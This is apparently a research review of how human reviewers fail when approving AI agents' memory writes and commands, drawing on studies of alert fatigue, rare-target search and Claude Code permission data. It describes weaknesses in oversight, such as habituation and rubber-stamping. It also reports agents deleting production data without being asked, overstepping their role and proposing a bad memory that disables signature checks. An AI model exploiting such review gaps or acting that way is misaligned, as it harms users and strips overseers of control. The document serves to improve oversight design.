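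- The prompt looked like the sixty before it, so she barely took in the words. This is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence.
- Most of the prompts had been useless to her, and she had given up sorting them. Hospitals call this alert fatigue.
- She had been reading for half an hour and her concentration was slipping, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance.
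- She read the note, but after sixty harmless memories she needed a lot of convincing that one could be bad. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an error known as the low-prevalence effect.
- The agent is nearly always right, so she relied on it instead of checking. This is complacency towards automation.

The remedy depends on the cause. Redesigning the prompt might help a habituated reviewer, but not one who read every word and trusted the agent. Nearly all the evidence comes from security warnings, clinical alerts and searches of images, so it applies to memory writes only by analogy.

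### Habituation to a familiar prompt

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked habituation over five days in a row. Each day, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 40 computer security warnings four times each day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed between showings, for example by gaining a red background or a small jiggle.

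Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as people saw the warnings repeatedly. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined overall. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

Tiredness could have caused a similar decline, so the researchers also showed 20 new pictures of software each day. A tired person should respond less to new pictures as well as old ones. Comparing the two let the researchers separate the effect of repetition from that of a long session in a scanner.

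People who look less at a warning don't necessarily make worse decisions, because they may recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking Android apps from a store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and the students had passed a quiz on these.

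At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so far fewer than 96 prompts a night can produce a large decline.

However, nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues point out that this was true of both groups, and the group with changing warnings still did better. That is good evidence that appearance matters, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in either group came from habituation and how much from learning that ignoring the warnings did no harm.

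Each prompt for a memory write shows new text in the same frame. In a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A reviewer could similarly approve the signature note because it appeared in the same box as a note about short descriptions.

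Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. Frequent notices such as "Saved 2 memories" might therefore make people respond less to a prompt that needs a decision. The remedy in those experiments was to make the warnings look different or require a different kind of interaction.

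For memory writes, the prompt's appearance should change according to the content. If the prompt looks unusual only when a memory is a procedure or turns off a safeguard, the design attracts the reviewer's attention and shows her which memories need it most. The software must use that design rarely, or she will get used to it too.

### Alerts that are mostly useless

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccines and tests. An influential review by van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians override 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for such high override rates. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might respond less to each alert as it becomes familiar.

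The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

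Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less responsive, but the number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so "workload" is a misleading name for the cause. The study was observational, though, and clinicians with many reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, for whom standard advice was less suitable.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians responded less to a particular reminder over time. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak in responses and then a decline. That decline probably had another cause, because patients who come in late in the flu season have often been vaccinated elsewhere. These findings seem to conflict with the results of Vance and colleagues, and with a trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell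 from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. One explanation is that the New York clinicians in Ancker's study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped noticing the format long before the six new reminders appeared.

Repeated requests are the obvious ones to cut. After clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its later repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts the figure was 99.9%, so asking again almost never changed the decision. An agent that encounters the same failed installation every night could likewise propose the signature note every night in slightly different words. Software that recognised the earlier rejection could drop the proposal or at least show the reviewer her earlier decision.

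Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A programmer in the middle of fixing a bug would probably also dismiss an agent's request to save a memory.

Removing useless alerts solves only part of the problem. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, but the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell only from 93% to 86%.

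### Concentration that slips during a session

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline during a long watch, even if the observer started out alert and knows exactly what to look for. It declines because the observer has to sustain attention with little to respond to, so shorter sessions, breaks and a change of reviewer can help. The company could split the 48-minute review into two sittings or between two people.

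*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in classic vigilance experiments were brief, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A pending memory also stays in view, so a reviewer who notices a ten-second lapse in concentration can reread it, whereas someone who misses a brief flash cannot look again. Watching an agent's commands scroll past in real time is closer to a vigilance task than working through a saved list.

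Fatigue and habituation would both cause more mistakes later in the session, so the company couldn't tell them apart just by counting errors. It could use the same logic as the brain-scanning experiment and give some late prompts a new design. If the reviewer caught more bad memories in those prompts, habituation would be a likely cause. If the new design made no difference, a break would be better to try.

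### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

Such errors might come from failing to see the target or from pressing the wrong key too quickly. To find out which, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave 20 people a similar task and let half of them take back their previous answer with a keypress.

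| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Most of the extra misses disappeared when participants could correct themselves, so people had often noticed the tool just after answering "no". They made these mistakes even though the researchers had told everyone that tools would be rare, asked them to resist answering "no" automatically, and offered a break after every 200 displays.

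*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reported that radiologists missed a much higher percentage of cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session where half showed cancer, and the percentage missed was much lower. This was evidence against Fleck and Mitroff's earlier argument that rarity was unlikely to explain missed cancers. They had reasoned that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image, while people in their own experiment answered in less than three.

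*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found that rarity didn't increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before saying that one was present, but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could distinguish targets from everything else. The average shift in the evidence they demanded was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. It may be an overestimate, because shifts were bigger in small studies than in large ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

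The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to say "no", which confirms that there is little to find. Memory reviewers seldom get such feedback and may not learn of a bad approval for weeks, if ever, so laboratory results with constant feedback probably exaggerate the effect on them.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of searches in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they were less familiar with them. Bad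 memories come in many kinds, so even if 1% of memories are bad, a reviewer might see one particular kind, such as an instruction to turn off signature checks, only once in several thousand memories.

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes work by Wolfe and colleagues that tried several remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback between stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. For the overnight agent, this would mean giving the reviewer perhaps ten practice memories in the morning, half of them bad, and telling her how she did before she turned to the real list.

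A system could also plant test cases in the list, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest an easier step, which is an undo button that stays available for a few seconds or until the end of the session. It would help with hasty clicks, but not when the reviewer had read a false note and believed it.

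### Relying on an agent that is usually right

Complacency is a response to the agent rather than the prompt, and it develops when the agent has a good record and the reviewer has other demands on her time. She may read every word of the signature note and still not open the page it came from, because the agent's last sixty notes were fine. The agent's record justifies some of this trust, so complacency is hard to cure just by telling people to be careful.

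In 1983, Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

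An agent that records one kind of memory accurately may still be unreliable with another. It can read the project's files to find out whether the tests need a local database, so it will usually get that right. Chen and colleagues audited proposals that users had ignored and found that agents do much worse at recording what a user agreed to. The company could keep separate error rates for facts about the code, user preferences and procedures, and show the reviewer the relevant one. Telling her that three of the last 40 procedures were bad gives her a better reason to check than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

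Showing the source of each memory also helps prevent complacency, because it gives the reviewer something to check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the software makes a recommendation, it should do so after the reviewer has formed her own view.

### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates two factors that affect a reviewer's mistakes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell bad memories from harmless ones. The criterion is how suspicious a memory has to look before she rejects it. In these terms, Caruso and colleagues found that rarity changes the criterion but leaves sensitivity about the same.

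Suppose every memory gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion, which varies from one memory to the next. For harmless memories, the feeling follows a bell curve centred on 0. For bad ones, the curve has the same width but is centred on d′, measured in standard deviations. If she wants to minimise the total cost of her mistakes, she should reject a memory when her suspicion exceeds

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

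where ln is the natural logarithm and

β = (harmless memories ÷ bad memories) × (cost of rejecting a harmless one ÷ cost of approving a bad one)

The first part of β captures rarity and the second captures what is at stake.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 is fairly good at telling bad memories from harmless ones. If half of all memories were bad and both kinds of mistake were equally serious, β would be 1 and her best threshold would also be 1. She would catch 84% of the bad memories and wrongly reject 16% of the harmless ones.

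Now suppose only 1% are bad, so 10,000 proposed memories include 100 bad ones and 9,900 harmless ones. If both mistakes still matter equally, β is 99 and the best threshold rises to 3.3. Even with full attention and the best use of what she sees, she catches only about 10 of the 100 bad memories and rejects about 5 harmless ones. With her old threshold, she would catch 84 bad memories but reject about 1,570 harmless ones.

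The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. If approving a bad memory does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one, β falls to about 2 and the best threshold to 1.34. The reviewer should then catch about 74 bad memories and reject about 890 harmless ones. A reviewer who applies the equal-harm threshold to memories like the signature note may be paying attention but not know how much harm a bad one can do.

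The calculation also suggests two ways to help her without asking her to concentrate harder. One is to let her put a doubtful memory on hold for a colleague instead of deleting it. A false alarm then does little harm, so she can act on weaker evidence. The other is to remove harmless memories before she sees them. If a filter safely approved 9,000 of the harmless ones, 900 harmless and 100 bad memories would remain. Assuming that misses and false alarms are equally harmful and d′ stays the same, her best threshold would fall to 2.1 and she would catch about 46 bad memories instead of 10. Real filters will let some bad memories through, which reduces the benefit.

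So far the model has left out the cost of reading. At 50 cents per memory, reading all 10,000 costs $5,000. If each of the 100 bad memories does $20 of damage, together they can do only $2,000, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than she saved, and approving everything unread would be the sensible choice. If each bad memory does $1,000 of damage, $100,000 is at stake and careful reading easily pays for itself.

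When someone approves a request without reading it, the damage may fall on someone else. A programmer who approves a bad procedure for a shared memory store without reading it saves thirty seconds, but one of her 11 colleagues may have to clean up afterward. Her choice can be reasonable for her but bad for the company.

### What an approval rate can show

These calculations make it risky to infer inattention from a high approval rate. Here is how five reviewers would deal with the same 10,000 memories, on average:

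| Reviewer | Bad memories caught (of 100) | Harmless memories rejected (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads carefully, treats both mistakes as equally costly | 10 | 5 | 99.85% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Rejects 100 memories at random | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Reads carefully, treats a bad approval as 50 times as costly | 74 | 890 | 90.4% |

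The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, and the rate of the reviewer who reads nothing differs from theirs by only one percentage point. The high approval rates that companies have published for coding agents' actions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. This doesn't prove that nobody was reading them, because clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, including information about the patient that the software lacks. The researchers didn't review individual overrides to see which were mistakes, so they couldn't conclude that a lower override rate would mean fewer mistaken overrides.

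A long run of approvals is also weaker evidence than it seems that a reviewer has stopped reading. If 1% of memories are bad and they occur independently, there is a 38% chance that a night's 96 memories include no bad ones. In a run of 500, the chance is less than 1%, so a reviewer who approved all 500 almost certainly approved at least one bad memory. Even then, she may have read it and failed to recognise that it was bad.

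Measuring attention requires knowing the right answers. Vance and colleagues chose the forbidden permissions themselves, so the fall from 87% to 55% in their study is a real decline in performance. Evans and colleagues knew which of the mammograms they had planted showed cancer. A company can measure its reviewer's attention by having an expert judge a sample of past approvals, or by testing whether the reviewer would approve a few known bad memories that can't reach the agent.

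Review times can also help show whether a reviewer read a request. Nobody can read a 40-word procedure in half a second, so a reviewer who approves one that quickly didn't read it then, though she may have seen the text before. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that she read it, since she may have been doing something else.

### What carries over to reviewing memories

Habituation probably carries over to memory prompts, because it depends on seeing the same prompt format repeatedly, and the format is much the same whether the request concerns an app or a memory. The effects of repeated and irrelevant requests probably carry over too. Memory prompts may be more monotonous than clinical alerts, since most agent notes are short, harmless sentences about the same project.

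The effect of rarity is harder to predict. It occurs in radiologists as well as students, and it comes from how people decide rather than how well they see, which suggests it could also affect readers of text. But deciding whether a memory is bad partly means drawing a line between categories, and the opposite can happen in such judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. A memory reviewer who gets no feedback might therefore become stricter as bad memories become rarer, and start rejecting harmless notes because they are the worst ones left.

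The laboratory effect sizes shouldn't carry over directly. A person searching 18 pictures for a tool can stop looking too soon, but a one-sentence memory has little to search. A long procedure with one dangerous step is more like the picture task, since the reviewer may stop reading before she reaches that step. Hasty keypresses should also be less of a problem for someone who spends thirty seconds on each memory than for someone who answers every three seconds, but a reviewer who starts clicking quickly loses that advantage.

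A bad memory is also harder to recognise than a tool in a picture. Anyone can recognise a hammer once someone points to it, so the main problem is getting people to look properly. But a reviewer can look straight at the false note about the test server's nightly reset and still believe it. Breaks, practice sessions and changing designs won't help her there, because she lacks the information to tell that the note is false, but showing her the source and its date might. In the example where 1% of memories are bad and both kinds of error are equally bad, raising her sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 3 would let her catch about 49 of the 100 bad memories instead of 10, while rejecting only about 12 harmless ones.

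## What has been measured when people approve agents' actions

Researchers have mainly studied people approving AI agents' requests to run commands, edit files or go online. The measurements below concern such actions or the code that agents write, not memory writes. They are still more relevant to the software company's problem than studies of mammograms, because the person is judging something an AI agent proposed.

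### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to explain a change to the agent's default settings. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or modifying files. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow these actions. The experiment compared the two approaches.

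A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the words on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

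The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
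| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have helped very little. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. A person who knew the classifier was unsure about a particular command might do better, but nobody in this experiment had that information.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

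The students in Vance and colleagues' Android experiment knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and they started much higher, at 87%. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the gap makes it plausible that clear instructions help at least as much as shorter sessions. The software company could tell its reviewer to reject any memory that switches off a security check, instead of just asking her to look for bad ones.

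### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, was defending a decision to change the product's default, and developed the classifier that the testers were compared with. Chance is not a serious concern for the main figure, 13.6%, because the sample is large enough to keep the 95% margin of error to about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether these testers behaved like people using an agent for their own work.

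The paid testers' own work was not at risk. A programmer who sees a command that would delete her project has a strong reason to stop it, and she knows which folders matter. A paid tester may reasonably assume that the environment is disposable and that approving is the quickest way to finish. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The lack of personal risk seems likely to have had the larger effect, in which case 13.6% is too low for people working on their own projects.

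Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, and those who struggled with the task may have had longer sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If 100 got the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, the 5% would represent five people.

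The late commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous than the early ones, since auto mode's classifier did not miss more of them. The decline therefore has more to do with the testers than with the commands, and could come from habituation, tiredness or a growing belief that nothing in the test environment mattered. Dangerous commands were also very rare, which makes people less ready to report one.

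Anthropic also omits a more basic figure, the share of harmless commands that the testers rejected. If that share was also 13%, the testers could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, and better information would help. If it was close to zero, they could recognise some danger but needed a stronger reason to refuse.

The experiment also compares auto mode with typical rather than careful approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) acknowledges that someone who carefully checks every action by hand would arguably be worse off with the classifier. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

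Independent reaction has been limited. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but not of the tester study. No independent replication of that study appears to have been published. The closest is a separate experiment by Yan with 113 people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that experiment explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's role.

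Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

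Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

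### What Claude Code users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, although the rate alone isn't proof. The share of refusals fell from 7% to 3% in less than five months. People may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to another mode.

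Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they haven't simply lost the habit of saying no. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, describe the work in plain words, and give the user a chance to say what she wants. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than responses to danger. A proposed memory about how a user likes her code tested may get similar attention, because she has an opinion about it. Ninety-six notes about someone else's overnight session are more like permission prompts.

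The approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have turned some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Other users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for the shell, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, allowing any such program permits nearly as much as allowing any shell command. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written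 a rule. Even if they cover only the rule writers, about a quarter of all active command-line users had given an agent close to unlimited permission.

A person who writes one of these rules may only want the agent to stop asking about its tests. But the rule has no expiry date, and the agent can later use it for something quite different. A similar rule for memories, such as "save anything about packages", sounds harmless but would let the agent save the signature note without asking.

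People who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic usage study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of judging each command in advance. Users can't do this during an unattended run, and even those who are watching have little to notice when the agent saves a memory in the background.

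### When approval fails and files are lost

Usage figures show how often people approve actions, but not what happens when they approve the wrong one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking.) Most came from GitHub, where users describe software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Among the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

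The researchers developed their categories by reading 100 reports themselves. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. A report could have several causes. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the software around the model in 218, and user review in 105.

Those 105 cases involved automatic approval or uninformative prompts, so they shouldn't be read as people approving things carelessly. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the agent didn't ask at all. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. (Six reports must have involved both, since the two numbers add up to 111.) One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so even a user who read the prompt carefully would not have known what she was approving.

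Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the reports alone can't establish it. People rarely report commands they refused, so the collection doesn't show how much harm prompts prevented. It also lacks a count of all sessions with and without automatic approval. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, a fair number of accidents would happen in them even if prompts made no difference.

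In the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks caused a loss that nobody could fully reverse, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Users noticed file damage immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of discovery was known. Bad memories are usually easier to undo but take longer to notice, so prompts beforehand matter less for them and later checks matter more.

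### Habit and time pressure

Salerno and colleagues asked people why they clicked "approve", which the prompts and accident reports don't show. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code, Copilot and Codex. They then surveyed 115 practitioners about the main findings, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
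|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Habit came up repeatedly in the interviews. One participant worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and the participant said that "after that, I stopped caring". Another clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

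Time pressure had a similar effect. One participant often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they tested and shipped what the agent produced without reading any of it. Both had decided that finishing mattered more than reviewing, which doesn't necessarily mean they had grown used to the prompts. Redesigning the prompt probably wouldn't have changed much.

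Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This is a problem for memorywire's optional feature that automatically approves writes similar to those a reviewer has consistently approved. If a reviewer approved sixty notes about packages without reading them, the software would then approve the sixty-first without asking her.

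The participants were volunteers from the researchers' contacts, Reddit and social media, who may have had stronger views on permissions than most users. People also tend to overstate their diligence. 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Some of that difference may come from people who sensibly looked for risky requests and skimmed the others.

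Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company can't assume that its most careful code reviewer will be equally careful with an agent's other requests.

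Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, and one of Salerno's interviewees said that reading "horror stories" had made them more cautious.

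Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt to approve a memory write can easily include a diff, since the old and new text are usually short.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't always a mistake, because some actions are familiar or low-risk. Their survey can't show whether scrutiny declines during a session, and they list such a decline as a hypothesis for future studies. Anthropic's experiment supports the hypothesis, subject to the uncertainties about session length described above.

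### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Code review provides some evidence of change over months. When an agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes to a shared project, a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. This process resembles a staged write more than a permission prompt does, because the reviewer sees finished work and can usually take her time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the earlier and later part of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

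General leniency doesn't explain the change, because approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over roughly the same period. The size of the agents' pull requests also hardly changed. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it deserves more approvals and gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers couldn't rule this out, because the agents received updates during those months and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

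The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. A company that measured how long an agent's memories stayed pending would have the same problem, and to measure reading time it would need to record when the reviewer opened each one.

### The missing experiment on memory writes

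No published experiment appears to have measured how well people approve or reject an agent's memory writes. The nearest studies had other aims. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) used outside human judgments to check an automatic system that decides which memories to save, but did not test the people making those judgments. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, asked users how they thought memories were created and whether they noticed updates. Munirathinam's planned study of memorywire would mainly measure speed.

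A useful experiment would need memories whose quality the researchers already knew. They could mix harmless memories with several kinds of bad ones, such as dangerous procedures, outdated facts, private details and records of approvals the user never gave. They would need to report results for each kind separately, because a reviewer might catch nearly every instruction to disable a security check but hardly any false but plausible facts. They would also have to count the harmless memories that people rejected, which Anthropic's report omits.

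An experiment to measure fatigue should have everyone review the same number of memories, with the bad ones in random positions. Otherwise, only people with long sessions would reach the fiftieth prompt. If each person saw only one bad memory, the experiment would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, and nearly 400 per group for a fall from 50% to 40%. Showing each person several bad memories would reduce the number of people needed, but they would also learn to expect bad memories. Spreading the bad memories over a few weeks of normal work would be slower but more realistic.

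The choice of reviewers could change the result. An experiment that used only outsiders, as Anthropic's did, would miss errors that only the user can spot, as in the audiobook case, and so would underestimate the value of asking her. Researchers should therefore compare people who took part in the original conversation with colleagues who see only the proposed memory. They could also show half of each group where the memory came from, to test whether this improves decisions or only makes people more confident.

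The reviewers should have something at stake, ideally because the memories concern their own projects. This is safe if the software keeps the planted memories from the agent whatever the reviewer decides, without telling the reviewer. The researchers could then load each person's approved and edited memories into a separate copy of the agent and give it a series of later tasks. Unlike a count of correct decisions, this would show how much harm each mistake did. It would also show how much work the agent has to repeat when a cautious reviewer rejects useful notes.

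## What happens when nobody is there to approve, or too much needs approval

Most of the people in these studies were at their keyboards when an agent asked for approval. But the software company's reviewer is asleep when the overnight agent proposes its 96 memories, so the software has to do something with each one before she can read it. In the morning, she has all 96 to review at once.

The software also won't ask for approval unless someone has built that step. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, unattended systems such as scheduled jobs "have no one to ask", and the approval prompts a developer configures in a coding tool apply to that tool, not to the developer's own program. A company that writes its own program for saving memories can't assume that the agent's permission settings cover it.

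### What to do with a write when the reviewer is away

| What the software does | What the agent loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent and waits | The rest of the night's work | The company gets tired of lost nights and turns approval off |
| Discards the write | The note, unless the agent works it out again | The agent proposes it again or puts the advice in another file |
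| Saves it after a time limit | Almost nothing | A bad memory takes effect unread |
| Stages it and continues | The note's use in other sessions until morning | Later work and later notes may depend on it |
| Lets the agent use it for this run only | Nothing until the run ends | A bad memory can do harm during the night |

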